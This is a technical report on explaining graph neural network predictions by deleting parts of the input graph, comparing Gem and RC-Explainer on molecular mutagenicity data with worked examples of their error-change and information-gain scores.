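# Explaining graph neural network predictions by deleting the rest of the graph and scoring the change

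## Graph neural networks, explanations of single predictions, and interventions

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as atoms joined by chemical bonds or people joined by friendships. Researchers use GNNs to predict the properties of molecules, recommend products and detect fraud. A GNN trained to classify molecules outputs a class, such as "toxic", and a probability, but the output does not show which atoms and bonds the prediction depends on.

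One way to explain a graph neural network's prediction is to delete part of the graph, run the network again on the remainder and measure how much its output changes. A small subgraph that accounts for most of the output serves as the explanation. *Generative Causal Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Lin, Lan and Li, 2021) introduced a method of this kind called Gem, which scores an edge by the change in the network's error. *Reinforced Causal Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced RC-Explainer, which scores an edge by the information it adds about the prediction.

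### Message passing and the computation graph

In nitromethane, a carbon atom is bonded to a nitrogen atom, which is also bonded to two oxygen atoms. Leaving out the three hydrogens, we can represent the molecule as a graph with four nodes and three edges. Each node has a feature vector, a list of numbers describing it. Here the vector needs only three entries, one per element: carbon is (1,0,0), nitrogen is (0,1,0) and each oxygen is (0,0,1).

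A GNN turns these features into a prediction by message passing. In each round, or layer, every node combines the vectors of its neighbours into one (the aggregate step) and uses the result to revise its own vector (the update step). In the notation of Wang and colleagues,

$$a_v^{(l)} = \mathrm{AGGREGATE}^{(l)}\big(\{z_u^{(l-1)} : u \in N_v\}\big), \qquad z_v^{(l)} = \mathrm{UPDATE}^{(l)}\big(z_v^{(l-1)}, a_v^{(l)}\big)$$

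where $z_v^{(l)}$ is the vector of node $v$ after $l$ layers, $z_v^{(0)}$ is its original feature vector and $N_v$ is the set of its neighbours.

Suppose both steps are plain addition. In the first round, the vectors of the nitrogen's neighbours, one carbon and two oxygens, sum to (1,0,2), and adding the nitrogen's own vector gives (1,1,2). The carbon's only neighbour is the nitrogen, so its vector becomes (1,1,0). In the second round, the carbon adds the nitrogen's new vector to its own and gets (2,2,2). The last 2 comes from the oxygen atoms, which are two bonds away. Real networks use more elaborate functions with trained weights, and many average the neighbours' vectors instead of summing them, but information still travels one edge per layer.

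To classify a whole molecule, the network then pools the vectors of all the nodes into a single vector, a step called the readout. A final layer converts that vector into one score per class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Scores of 2.2 for "mutagenic" and 0 for "non-mutagenic" become probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

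Because information moves one edge per layer, a node's vector after $L$ layers can depend only on nodes within $L$ edges of it. The final vector is a function of the node's own vector and its neighbours' vectors one layer earlier. Each of those depends in turn on vectors another layer back and up to one edge further out, and after $L$ steps the chain ends at the original features. This $L$-hop neighbourhood is the node's computation graph. For fixed weights, it contains everything that can affect the prediction, so an explainer can ignore the rest of the graph. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) starts from this fact. In graph classification, the readout takes in every node, so the computation graph is the entire graph.

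### Explaining one prediction

The explanations in this report are post-hoc, instance-level and model-agnostic. Post-hoc means that a separate procedure, the explainer, examines a trained network, the target GNN, without changing its weights. Instance-level (many papers write "local") means that the explanation concerns one prediction, for one molecule or one node. A model-agnostic explainer works with any GNN architecture.

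Gradient scores and learned masks are two older alternatives to deletion. A gradient score is the slope of the network's loss with respect to an edge's entry in the adjacency matrix, the table of 0s and 1s that records which nodes are joined. It describes the effect of an infinitesimal change to the edge, whereas deletion changes the entry from 1 to 0. A learned mask gives every edge a weight between 0 and 1 and tunes the weights until the weighted graph yields the original prediction. The network therefore has to process partial edges, while a deletion method keeps or removes whole ones. Ying and colleagues used a mask. They objected to gradients on graphs because, with discrete inputs, the slope can be very large over a very small interval and reveal little about the effect of removing an edge.

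Their method needs two quantities from information theory, and so do the deletion scores. Cross-entropy loss measures error against a given class: it is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to that class. If the class is "mutagenic" and the network gives it 0.9, the loss is 0.105; at 0.5 the loss is 0.693, and at 0.1 it is 2.303. Entropy measures how undecided the network is, with no reference to any correct answer:

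$$H(Y) = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.325, and an even split gives 0.693, the maximum for two classes. Swapping 0.9 and 0.1 leaves the entropy at 0.325 but raises the cross-entropy against the first class from 0.105 to 2.303.

GNNExplainer's stated aim is to find the subgraph $G_s$, with node features $X_s$, that has the greatest mutual information with the prediction $Y$:

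$$\max_{G_s} \; H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_s, X = X_s)$$

Mutual information measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its first term, the initial uncertainty, is constant because the target GNN is fixed, so the task is to find a subgraph, under a size limit, on which the network's prediction has the least uncertainty, or entropy. Such a subgraph could make the network confident of a different class from the one it originally predicted, so the formula does not support Ying and colleagues' claim that the subgraph in effect maximises the probability of the original prediction. The version they optimise avoids this problem by replacing entropy with cross-entropy against the predicted class.

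Trying every subgraph is impractical because a molecule with 30 bonds has about a billion sets of edges. GNNExplainer therefore multiplies the adjacency matrix by a mask of adjustable weights and optimizes the weights by gradient descent, with penalties that keep the mask small and push its entries towards 0 or 1. It then drops the edges with low weights. The method is model-agnostic in that it applies to any message-passing GNN, but it needs gradients from the network. Gem requires only the ability to submit graphs and read the predictions.

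To test the method, Ying and colleagues planted small patterns, such as a five-node "house", in artificial graphs and made each node's label depend on its place in the pattern, so they knew the right explanation in advance. GNNExplainer picked out the planted edges 17.1% better on average than the gradient and attention baselines, and up to 43.0% better on the hardest dataset. Later papers use GNNExplainer mainly as a baseline. In *CastX* (AAAI 2026), Yu, Chen and colleagues class it with the gradient methods as "association-based" and put Gem and RC-Explainer in a "causation-based" group that estimates the effects of interventions. The two groups are not fully distinct, because GNNExplainer also alters the input with a mask and reruns the network. The second group adds an explicit comparison between a run with a given part of the graph and a run without it.

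### Interventions and treatment effects

That comparison comes from the theory of causal inference. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding whatever would normally determine it; the usual notation is $do(X := x)$. Jiang, Liu and Xiong (2023), in *When Graph Neural Network Meets Causality*, give the standard definitions. The potential outcome $Y_i(t)$ is the outcome that individual $i$ would have under treatment $t$, and the individual treatment effect (ITE) is the difference between two of them:

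$$\mathrm{ITE}_i = Y_i(t') - Y_i(t)$$

Some papers, RC-Explainer's among them, call the same quantity the individual causal effect, or ICE.

Medical researchers can't compute this difference for an individual patient, because they can't observe how a patient who took a drug would have fared without it. They instead use averages over groups, ideally from a randomised trial, but an average can hide the fact that a drug helps some people and harms others.

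Interventions are much easier to test on a trained network. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which covers testing causal claims about the internals of neural networks, treats the network as a deterministic causal model, in which the input and the intervention determine every activation and the output. An experimenter can run the network with and without an edge and subtract one output from the other. Changing one input also leaves the others unchanged. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) makes this point about simple feed-forward networks, which have no connections among their input neurons. The same holds for a graph, where setting one bond's entry to 0 doesn't change the rest of the adjacency matrix.

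Wang and colleagues give the example of a molecule that their target GNN classed as mutagenic, meaning liable to cause genetic mutations. When they fed the network a single nitrogen–oxygen bond from a nitro group (one nitrogen atom with two oxygens), the probability of "mutagenic" was 0.72. With both nitrogen–oxygen bonds it was 0.95, so the effect of adding the second bond was 0.23. A nitrogen–carbon bond alone gave 0.31, and adding a carbon–carbon bond raised this to 0.35, an effect of only 0.04. These effects on the network's output can be computed exactly, but running the network cannot show whether a bond makes the real molecule damage DNA.

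### From hidden pixels to deleted edges

Before researchers explained predictions on graphs by removing part of the input, they did the same for image classifiers, covering regions of a picture and recording how far the network's confidence fell. In *CXPlain*, Schwab and Karlen (2019) extended this method to any model and justified it with the economist Clive Granger's definition of causality. Under that definition, $x$ causes $y$ if we can predict $y$ better with all available information than with everything except $x$. The definition assumes that the available information includes every relevant variable and that the cause comes before the effect. We usually can't verify either assumption with observational data, but both hold for a trained model because the inputs precede the output and, on deterministic hardware and software, nothing else influences the output.

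CXPlain's score for feature $i$ is the rise in loss when that feature is hidden:

$$\Delta\varepsilon_{X,i} = \mathcal{L}(y, \hat{y}_{X \setminus \{i\}}) - \mathcal{L}(y, \hat{y}_X)$$

Here $y$ is the true label, $\hat{y}_X$ the model's output on the full input and $\hat{y}_{X \setminus \{i\}}$ its output with feature $i$ masked, for instance by zeros or by the feature's average value. Suppose an image has two regions and the model gives the true class 0.9. Hiding region A lowers this to 0.5, and hiding region B lowers it to 0.85. With cross-entropy loss the scores are 0.588 and 0.057. CXPlain then divides each score by their sum, so that A receives 91% of the credit and B 9%. (The division makes sense as a sharing-out of credit only if hiding a feature never *reduces* the loss, which the definition does not guarantee.)

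Scoring $N$ training examples with $p$ features each takes $N(p+1)$ runs of the model. In CXPlain, Schwab and Karlen do these runs once and train a second network to predict the scores. Explaining a new input then takes only one pass through the second network and doesn't require the true label. On image classification, they found CXPlain more accurate than most existing methods and faster than the other model-agnostic ones.

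In 2020 Vu and Thai's PGM-Explainer perturbed nodes at random and fitted a Bayesian network, a model of which variables depend on which, to the resulting predictions. A year later, Gem adapted CXPlain's loss difference to graphs by scoring edges instead of features. Ying and colleagues had already noted that some edges matter only in combination, such as an edge that matters only because another path completes a cycle with it. RC-Explainer addresses this by scoring each new edge together with the edges it has already chosen.

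### The Mutagenicity data

Most later experiments on these methods use a large dataset of mutagenicity labels for molecules, which Kazius, McGuire and Bursi published in 2005. The most common laboratory test for mutagenicity, according to *Mutagenicity in a Molecule*, is the Ames test, which checks whether a compound causes genetic damage in bacteria. Bruce Ames introduced it in the early 1970s. *Feature combination networks for the interpretation of statistical machine learning models* reports that the dataset held 4,337 structures, from which the three researchers derived 29 toxicophores, molecular fragments associated with mutagenicity. The GitHub page *The Mutagenicity Dataset* lists 2,401 of the molecules as mutagens. The average molecule has about 30 atoms and 31 bonds.

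The GNNExplainer paper calls this dataset MUTAG and the Gem paper calls it Mutag, but in TUDataset, a standard collection of graph data, MUTAG is a different set with fewer than 200 molecules. The reported size also varies. Wang and colleagues give 4,337 in one place and 4,377 in another, and Yu and colleagues repeat 4,377, which looks like a one-digit error.

People who build explainers often use this dataset because chemists already know some of what makes a molecule mutagenic. Nitro groups, particularly on aromatic rings, are a recognised cause. Lin and colleagues counted them in 596 mutagenic molecules and 97 non-mutagenic ones, a ratio of about six to one in a dataset where mutagens outnumber the rest by only about five to four. For amino groups (a nitrogen with two hydrogens), the counts were 501 and 251. They also report that 32% of the non-mutagenic molecules contain at least one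 of the two groups, but their counts add up to at most 348 molecules, or 18% of the 1,936 non-mutagenic molecules in the full dataset. Either the counts cover a subset or one of the figures is wrong, so the ratios are safer to rely on than the totals.

The presence of a nitro group is still an imperfect standard for checking explanations. Lin and colleagues show a mutagenic molecule with neither a nitro nor an amino group. The atoms around a nitro group can also affect whether a molecule is mutagenic. *Recent Advances of DprE1 Inhibitors against Mycobacterium tuberculosis* describes a family of nitro compounds, candidate tuberculosis drugs, that all tested positive in the Ames test until chemists added a methyl group next to the nitro group, after which they tested negative. The target GNN may also have learned something other than the chemistry. The one that Wang and colleagues tried to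 explain was right about 81% of the time, and the one in the Gem experiments 88.5%, so an explanation that leaves out the nitro group might be faithful to a network that relies on something else.

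## Deleting everything outside a candidate subgraph

To find out whether a prediction depends on a particular group of bonds, an experimenter can feed the network those bonds and nothing else. The chosen group is the candidate subgraph, $G_s$, and the rest of the input graph $G$ is its complement, $G \setminus G_s$. The test has four steps:

1. Choose a candidate subgraph $G_s$.
2. Delete its complement from the input.
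3. Run the target GNN, with its weights unchanged, on what is left.
4. Compare the output with the output for a reference input, such as the full graph.

Suppose a network gives nitromethane, which has one carbon–nitrogen bond and two nitrogen–oxygen bonds, a 0.90 probability of being mutagenic. To test the pair of nitrogen–oxygen bonds as the candidate, the experimenter deletes its complement, the carbon–nitrogen bond, and the output might fall to 0.85. To test the carbon–nitrogen bond, the experimenter deletes both nitrogen–oxygen bonds, and the output might fall to 0.30. This network relies mostly on the nitrogen–oxygen pair.

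Jiang and colleagues describe both Gem and RC-Explainer in these terms. In their formulation, each candidate subgraph corresponds to an intervention on the input graph, namely the deletion of its complement, and the ITE of that intervention serves to evaluate the candidate's contribution to the prediction. With the full graph as the untreated case, the effect is

$$\mathrm{ITE}(G_s) = Y(G_s) - Y(G)$$

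where $Y$ is an outcome computed from the network's output: the error in Gem, and the information about the predicted class in RC-Explainer.

This formula measures the effect of deleting the complement, so a value near zero can indicate a good explanation, because the network's prediction barely changes without the complement. A large effect suggests that the deleted bonds matter to the prediction. In the nitromethane example, the ITE is −0.05 for the nitrogen–oxygen pair and −0.60 for the carbon–nitrogen bond.

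### Deleting one edge and keeping a few

Gem's basic operation looks like the opposite of this test, because it deletes a single edge $e$ and keeps everything else. But a candidate subgraph can be any size, including the whole graph minus one edge:

$$G_s = G \setminus \{e\} \quad\Rightarrow\quad G \setminus G_s = \{e\}$$

If a candidate contains every edge except $e$, deleting everything outside it means deleting $e$. In nitromethane, running the model on the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds tests that pair as an explanation. The same run also gives Gem's measurement for the carbon–nitrogen bond, since Gem attributes the change to the deleted bond.

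RC-Explainer starts with no edges and adds one at a time. To score a new edge $e$, Wang and colleagues compare two interventions, feeding the network the previously chosen edges with $e$ and then without it. Each intervention deletes the remaining edges of the original graph.

Both methods therefore compare a graph that contains $e$ with the same graph without it. Let $v(S)$ be the network's output when the input contains only the edges in a set $S$, and let $E$ be the set of all edges. Leaving aside the scale on which each method measures the output, the comparisons are

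$$\text{Gem: } v(E) - v(E \setminus \{e\}) \qquad\qquad \text{RC-Explainer: } v(S \cup \{e\}) - v(S)$$

Gem measures what an edge adds when all the others are present, and RC-Explainer measures what it adds to the few edges chosen so far. If $S$ grows until it contains everything except $e$, the comparisons become identical. Before that point they can differ a great deal, because the missing edges might duplicate the role of $e$ or be needed to complete it. (Gem does not stop at single deletions: after ranking the edges it removes them cumulatively, so its later runs are on reduced graphs too.)

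### Explanation by feature removal

In *Explaining by Removing* (2020), Covert, Lundberg and Lee describe a family of methods that explain a model by removing parts of its input. They classify each method by how it removes features, which aspect of the model's behaviour it analyses, and how it summarises each feature's influence. Their shorter paper, *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), counts 26 existing methods in the framework. Every such method is based on a function like $v$, which gives the model's behaviour for each set of features left in. Wang and colleagues cite this principle as the foundation of RC-Explainer's scores.

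SubgraphX, published by Yuan and colleagues in 2021, also fits this classification. It searches for a subgraph and scores it with Shapley values, a game-theory method that averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of other features. The graph network library DGL includes an implementation.

| Method | What it removes | What it measures | How it assigns credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gem | Edges | Error against the true label | Change when an edge leaves the graph |
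| RC-Explainer | Edges | Information about the predicted class | Change when an edge joins those already chosen |
| SubgraphX in DGL | Nodes | Probability of the class being explained | Average change from including the subgraph |

Removing a feature should ideally withhold its value from the model, but deleting an edge from a molecular graph represents the bond as absent rather than unknown. This is because a 0 in the adjacency matrix is the normal way to represent two atoms with no bond between them. Covert and colleagues prove that removal-based explanations measure the information each feature provides, but only under certain conditions, and deleting edges does not guarantee those conditions.

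### Full graph or empty graph as the reference

Gem's single-edge scores use the full graph as the reference. To score a whole subgraph, Wang and colleagues use the empty graph, which they call an uninformative reference, and measure how much adding the subgraph increases the information that the network's output contains about the prediction.

When the score is a plain difference in output, the choice between subtracting $v(G)$ and $v(\emptyset)$ can change the sign of a score but not the ranking of candidates for one molecule, because the two scores differ by $v(G) - v(\emptyset)$ for every candidate. In Wang and colleagues' example, a nitrogen–carbon bond on its own gave a probability of 0.31 for "mutagenic". If the network's output for an empty graph were 0.50, the bond would have an effect of −0.19 and count as evidence against mutagenicity, but if that output were 0.20, the effect would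 be +0.11.

It is also unclear what an empty graph is. If it has no nodes, a readout that averages the node vectors has nothing to average, so the programmer has to supply a value. *Reinforced Causal Explainer for GNN论文笔记*, a set of Chinese reading notes, quotes parts of RC-Explainer's released code. In that code, the policy network (the part of the explainer that picks the next edge) uses a vector of zeros before it has selected any edges. The quoted reward function has no separate term for the target GNN's output on an empty graph.

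Another option is to keep the atoms and delete every bond. For nitromethane, the network would still receive one carbon, one nitrogen and two oxygens, which might be enough to classify the molecule as a nitro compound. In node classification, the natural equivalent is to keep the target node and delete its neighbours. Jiang and colleagues describe a method by Feng and colleagues that predicts a node's class from its own features alone, then uses a second classifier to choose between that prediction and the original one.

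### What "delete" means in practice

Gem and RC-Explainer delete edges, whereas the SubgraphX code in DGL removes nodes along with all their edges. Removing the nitrogen from nitromethane, for example, also removes its three bonds. An explainer could instead keep the nitrogen and set its features to zero, much as CXPlain masks part of an image. The graph would keep all its edges, and messages would still pass through the nitrogen, so information about the oxygens would reach the carbon after two layers.

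Deleting edges can leave a node with no connections, and the programmer must decide whether the readout still includes it. Suppose a graph has one carbon, one nitrogen and two oxygens, and the candidate is a single nitrogen–oxygen bond. The network performs one round of message passing, in which each atom adds its neighbors' vectors to its own. With features in the order carbon, nitrogen, oxygen, both atoms in the candidate end up with the vector (0,1,1). If the explainer discards the other two atoms, the average and the entrywise maximum over the nodes are both (0,1,1). If it keeps them, the average is (0.25, 0.5, 0.75) and the maximum is (1,1,1), which has a 1 for carbon even though the candidate contains no carbon.

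The target GNNs in the two papers use different readouts. Lin and colleagues used a maximum readout for graph classification, and the code quoted in *Reinforced Causal Explainer for GNN论文笔记* uses an average. Wang and colleagues define a graph as a set of edges with their endpoints, which excludes stranded nodes. Their code builds a new graph from the selected edges with a function called `relabel_graph`, whose name suggests that it renumbers the nodes after dropping the stranded ones. Lin and colleagues define a computation graph by its nodes, adjacency matrix and features. If this definition is read literally, deleting an edge changes only the adjacency matrix, so a stranded node remains.

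When Gem removes edges cumulatively from a molecule, it keeps only the largest connected piece of what remains. Nitrobenzene, for example, is a ring of six carbons with a nitro group attached. If Gem deletes the bond between the ring and the nitro group, it also discards the nitro group, which is the smaller piece. The change in error then comes from losing three bonds, but Gem records all of it as the weight of the bond it deleted. Lin and colleagues want connected explanations in chemistry because functional groups are connected, and they consider the rule unnecessary for graphs of cells in tissue images. For a prediction about a single node, the published algorithm has no step to ensure that the largest piece contains that node.

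An edge may also be stored as two directed edges. RC-Explainer's code apparently does this for each bond and selects the two directions separately. The reading notes record an array in the code with 4,016 candidate edges for a batch of 64 graphs, or about 63 per graph, which is twice the average of 31 bonds in the mutagenicity data. If so, an explanation can contain the message from an oxygen to a nitrogen without the message back, and 10% of the edges need not correspond to 10% of the bonds.

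GNNExplainer tunes its mask on a graph with fractional edge weights, so the network may make a different prediction on the subgraph it finally reports. Deleting whole edges avoids this mismatch because the network runs on the candidate subgraph itself.

### Deletion changes the messages that remain

Even whole-edge deletion can do more than remove messages. The target GNNs in the Gem experiments were graph convolutional networks (GCNs), a common design by Kipf and Welling. In a standard GCN, the message from node $u$ to node $v$ has the weight

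$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_u d_v}}$$

where $d$ is the node's degree, meaning its number of neighbours plus one. The extra one is for a self-loop, an edge through which each node passes its own vector to itself.

In nitromethane, the nitrogen has three neighbours. Counting self-loops, its degree is 4 and each oxygen's degree is 2, so a message from an oxygen to the nitrogen has a weight of $1/\sqrt{8}$, or 0.354. Suppose the candidate is one nitrogen–oxygen bond, so that the explainer deletes the nitrogen's other two bonds. The nitrogen's degree falls to 2, and the weight of the remaining oxygen's message rises by about 41%, to $1/\sqrt{4}$, or 0.5. The weight of the nitrogen's message to itself doubles, from 0.25 to 0.5.

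The oxygen thus has more influence on the nitrogen in the reduced graph than in the molecule, and the change in output combines this effect with the loss of the deleted bonds. The weight rises by 41% whenever a node's degree falls from 4 to 2 and its neighbour's degree stays the same, and by more if the neighbour also loses edges. Lin and colleagues describe the GCN's aggregation as a plain mean, which would make the same deletion double the weight of every remaining message to the nitrogen.

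The same deletion on the same molecule changes the computation somewhat differently in other architectures. For the mutagenicity data, Wang and colleagues used a graph isomorphism network (GIN), which adds up the neighbours' vectors without dividing by the degree, so deleting an edge doesn't change the weights of the other messages. However, an average readout still divides by fewer atoms if the atoms left without bonds are also removed.

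An explainer could avoid the reweighting by calculating the weights on the full graph and then multiplying the deleted edges' messages by 0. This would isolate the effect of losing those messages. But the network would then process the subgraph differently from an ordinary input of the same shape, so the result would not show what the network predicts for that subgraph.

### Sufficiency and necessity

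Deletion supports two tests of a finished explanation. In the sufficiency test, we delete the complement and see whether the candidate alone keeps the prediction. In the necessity test, we delete the candidate and see whether the rest of the graph loses the prediction. If $f$ gives the predicted class, the conditions for passing are

$$\text{sufficient: } f(G_s) = f(G) \qquad\qquad \text{necessary: } f(G \setminus G_s) \neq f(G)$$

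A candidate is necessary exactly when the rest of the graph is not sufficient. The full graph is always sufficient, so the sufficiency test is informative only for small candidates.

The `torch_geometric.explain.metric.fidelity` function in the PyTorch Geometric software library calculates two scores. Fidelity− is how often the prediction changes when the model receives only the subgraph, and fidelity+ is how often it changes when the subgraph is removed from the full graph. A good explanation has a low fidelity− and a high fidelity+.

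Both papers mainly measure accuracy with sufficiency tests. Lin and colleagues feed each explanation to the target GNN and count how often it leads to the right prediction, and Wang and colleagues count how often the top-ranked edges are enough to recover the original class. Gem's initial scores, however, come from deleting single edges, which tests necessity.

A network with two edges, $a$ and $b$, shows why the difference matters. It outputs either 0.9 ("mutagenic") or 0.1 ("non-mutagenic"). In one version either edge alone is enough for 0.9, and in the other both are required.

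| Edges in the input | Output if either edge suffices | Output if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| $a$ only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| $b$ only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If either edge suffices on its own, neither is necessary, so deleting only $a$ or only $b$ from the full graph doesn't change the output. Single-edge deletion therefore gives both edges a score of zero, even though deleting them together lowers the output by 0.8. Adding edges to an empty graph gives a different result, because whichever of the two is added first raises the output by 0.8 and the other adds nothing.

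If the network needs both edges, each is necessary but neither is sufficient. Deleting either edge causes a drop of 0.8, so single-edge deletion works well. Adding edges one at a time gives the first edge no credit and the second the entire 0.8. Shapley values average over the two orders and assign 0.4 to each edge. They assign the same values when either edge is enough on its own, so they don't distinguish between the two cases.

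Lin and colleagues acknowledge that edges do not contribute independently, since a cycle can make one node both a direct and a two-step neighbour of another. But their justification for scoring edges one at a time assumes that the selections of edges are conditionally independent. In *OrphicX*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2022) instead looked for causal factors in a learned latent space, a compressed numerical representation of the graph.

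Real molecules can combine substitutes and partners. For example, a molecule might have two nitro groups, and the network might need both nitrogen–oxygen bonds of a group but only one of the groups. Every single-edge test then gives zero for all four bonds, because deleting one from the full graph leaves the other group intact, and adding one to the empty graph completes neither group.

Testing edges in sequence solves this case. Once an explainer has deleted one bond from the first group, deleting a bond from the second lowers the output, so it keeps the second group. An explainer that adds bonds has no change in output to guide its first choice, but after that only the chosen bond's partner raises the output. If each group needed three bonds, cumulative deletion would still work, but the second addition would also be unguided.

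## Scoring the deletion by model error or by information gain

Running the network on a reduced graph gives new probabilities, and an explainer has to turn the change into a score. In the examples so far, the score was one probability minus another. Gem and RC-Explainer compare logarithms of probabilities instead. Gem measures a difference in loss and RC-Explainer measures a difference in information, but the two formulas have the same form when the network classifies a molecule correctly.

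### Gem's error-change score

Lin and colleagues score an edge $e$ by the rise in the target GNN's loss when they delete it:

$$\Delta_e = \mathcal{L}\big(y, f(G \setminus \{e\})\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(y, f(G)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the target GNN, $y$ is the true label and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss function from the network's own training. For a classifier this is usually cross-entropy. If $p(y \mid G)$ is the probability of class $y$ when the input is $G$, the score becomes

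$$\Delta_e = -\ln p(y \mid G \setminus \{e\}) + \ln p(y \mid G) = \ln \frac{p(y \mid G)}{p(y \mid G \setminus \{e\})}$$

The score therefore depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. Halving a probability always scores 0.693 nats, whether it falls from 0.90 to 0.45 or from 0.02 to 0.01. A nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit.

A ratio also has no upper limit. If a deletion lowers the true class's probability from 0.9 to 0.001, the score is 6.8, although the probability has fallen by less than 0.9. This doesn't affect the ranking of single deletions from one molecule, because they all start from the same $p(y \mid G)$ and the edge whose deletion leaves the lowest probability comes first on either scale. It matters when an explainer pools scores from many molecules, as Gem does to train its second network, because a few very large values can dominate.

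### RC-Explainer's information-gain score

Wang and colleagues start from the plain difference between the network's outputs on the candidate subgraph and on an empty graph. They reject it because it makes no reference to the class they are trying to explain. Their score instead measures information about the predicted class $\hat{y}$:

$$A(G_s) = I(do(G_s); \hat{y}) - I(do(\emptyset); \hat{y})$$

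They define $I$ as an entropy minus a conditional entropy, $H(\hat{y}) - H(\hat{y} \mid G_s)$. The term $H(\hat{y})$ occurs in both halves of the score and cancels, which leaves

$$A(G_s) = H(\hat{y} \mid \emptyset) - H(\hat{y} \mid G_s), \qquad H(\hat{y} \mid G_s) = -\,p(\hat{y} \mid G)\,\ln p(\hat{y} \mid G_s)$$

The conditional term combines two runs of the network. Its weight, $p(\hat{y} \mid G)$, comes from the full graph, and the probability inside the logarithm comes from the reduced one. Substituting gives

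$$A(G_s) = p(\hat{y} \mid G)\,\ln \frac{p(\hat{y} \mid G_s)}{p(\hat{y} \mid \emptyset)}$$

To score a single edge $e_k$, Wang and colleagues replace the empty graph with $G_{k-1}$, the edges they have already chosen. Their equation 8 is

$$A(e_k \mid G_{k-1}) = -\,p(\hat{y} \mid G)\,\ln \frac{p(\hat{y} \mid G_{k-1})}{p(\hat{y} \mid G_{k-1} \cup \{e_k\})}$$

The minus sign only turns the fraction upside down, so the score is positive when the new edge raises the probability of the predicted class. Adding up the scores of $K$ successive edges, with $G_0 = \emptyset$, gives

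$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} A(e_k \mid G_{k-1}) = p(\hat{y} \mid G) \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[\ln p(\hat{y} \mid G_k) - \ln p(\hat{y} \mid G_{k-1})\big] = p(\hat{y} \mid G)\,\ln \frac{p(\hat{y} \mid G_K)}{p(\hat{y} \mid \emptyset)}$$

Every intermediate probability is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. The step scores therefore sum to the score of the finished subgraph, whatever order the edges are added in, although each edge's share can change with the order.

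### The reported bond probabilities

In Wang and colleagues' mutagenic molecule, one nitrogen–oxygen bond alone gave a probability of 0.72 and two gave 0.95. A nitrogen–carbon bond gave 0.31, or 0.35 with a carbon–carbon bond added. With the weight $p(\hat{y} \mid G)$ set to 1, the gains from the second bond in each pair are

$$\ln\frac{0.95}{0.72} = 0.277 \text{ nats} \qquad\qquad \ln\frac{0.35}{0.31} = 0.121 \text{ nats}$$

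On the probability scale, the second nitrogen–oxygen bond adds nearly six times as much as the carbon–carbon bond (0.23 against 0.04). On the logarithmic scale it adds only 2.3 times as much, because the carbon–carbon bond is added to a subgraph with a lower probability. The choice of scale therefore affects comparisons between edges added to different subgraphs, but not the choice among edges at one step, since those are all added to the same subgraph.

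The first bond's score depends on the probability the network gives the empty graph. If that is 0.50, the first nitrogen–oxygen bond scores 0.365. The second adds 0.277, so the two together score 0.642, which is $\ln(0.95/0.50)$. If the nitrogen–carbon bond is added to the empty graph instead, it scores −0.478, and adding the carbon–carbon bond brings the total to −0.357.

Wang and colleagues take a positive score to mean that an edge works together with the earlier ones, and a score near zero or below it to mean that the edge is redundant or unsuitable. The carbon–carbon bond shows the limits of that reading. Its score is positive, but the network still classifies the two-bond subgraph as non-mutagenic. (The reward that trains RC-Explainer adds a separate bonus or penalty for the class the subgraph receives.)

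### Comparing the two scores

With cross-entropy loss and a correct prediction, so that $y = \hat{y}$, the two edge scores are

$$\text{Gem: } \ln \frac{p(\hat{y} \mid G)}{p(\hat{y} \mid G \setminus \{e\})} \qquad\qquad \text{RC-Explainer: } p(\hat{y} \mid G)\,\ln \frac{p(\hat{y} \mid S \cup \{e\})}{p(\hat{y} \mid S)}$$

where $S$ is the set of edges chosen so far. If $S$ contains every edge except $e$, RC-Explainer's score is exactly $p(\hat{y} \mid G)$ times Gem's.

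| | Gem | RC-Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs compared | The full graph with and without the edge | The chosen edges with and without the new edge |
| Class | True label | Predicted class |
| Weight | 1 | Probability of the predicted class on the full graph |
| Meaning of a high score | The deleted edge matters | The added edge supports the prediction |

The weight is constant for any one molecule, so it doesn't change which edges rank highest. With two classes, it lies between 0.5 and 1, so it can at most halve a score. It gives confident predictions more influence when RC-Explainer learns from many molecules at once.

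The signs can be confusing because one run of the network can test both the deleted bonds and the ones that remain. In the nitromethane example, deleting the carbon–nitrogen bond lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.85 and raises the loss by $\ln(0.90/0.85) = 0.057$. This small increase gives the deleted bond a low score and means the two remaining bonds are a good explanation. Deleting the nitrogen–oxygen pair lowers the probability to 0.30 and raises the loss by 1.099, which means the pair is important and the remaining carbon–nitrogen bond is a poor explanation.

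RC-Explainer's subgraph score avoids this reversal by using the empty graph as its reference. If the empty graph gives 0.20, the nitrogen–oxygen pair scores 1.302 and the carbon–nitrogen bond scores 0.365, so the better candidate gets the higher score.

To check finished explanations, Lin and colleagues convert each probability to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and subtract the explanation's value from the full graph's. Small differences are again better, but the target is zero, because the difference is negative when the network is more confident on the explanation than on the full molecule. The difference is 0.46 for the nitrogen–oxygen pair and 3.04 for the carbon–nitrogen bond.

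### When the network is wrong

Lin and colleagues set out to explain the network's prediction, but they measure error against the true label. If the prediction is wrong, an edge that supports it can therefore get a negative score.

Suppose a molecule is non-mutagenic, but the network gives that class only 0.2 and predicts "mutagenic" with 0.8. Deleting a certain bond raises the true class to 0.5. Gem's score for the bond is

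$$-\ln 0.5 - (-\ln 0.2) = 0.693 - 1.609 = -0.916$$

The negative score puts the bond near the bottom of the ranking, even though the bond supports the prediction: deleting it lowers the probability of "mutagenic" from 0.8 to 0.5. Scoring the same deletion against the predicted class gives $\ln(0.8/0.5) = +0.470$. An explanation built from the edges with the highest true-label scores would favour edges that lower the probability of the class the network predicted.

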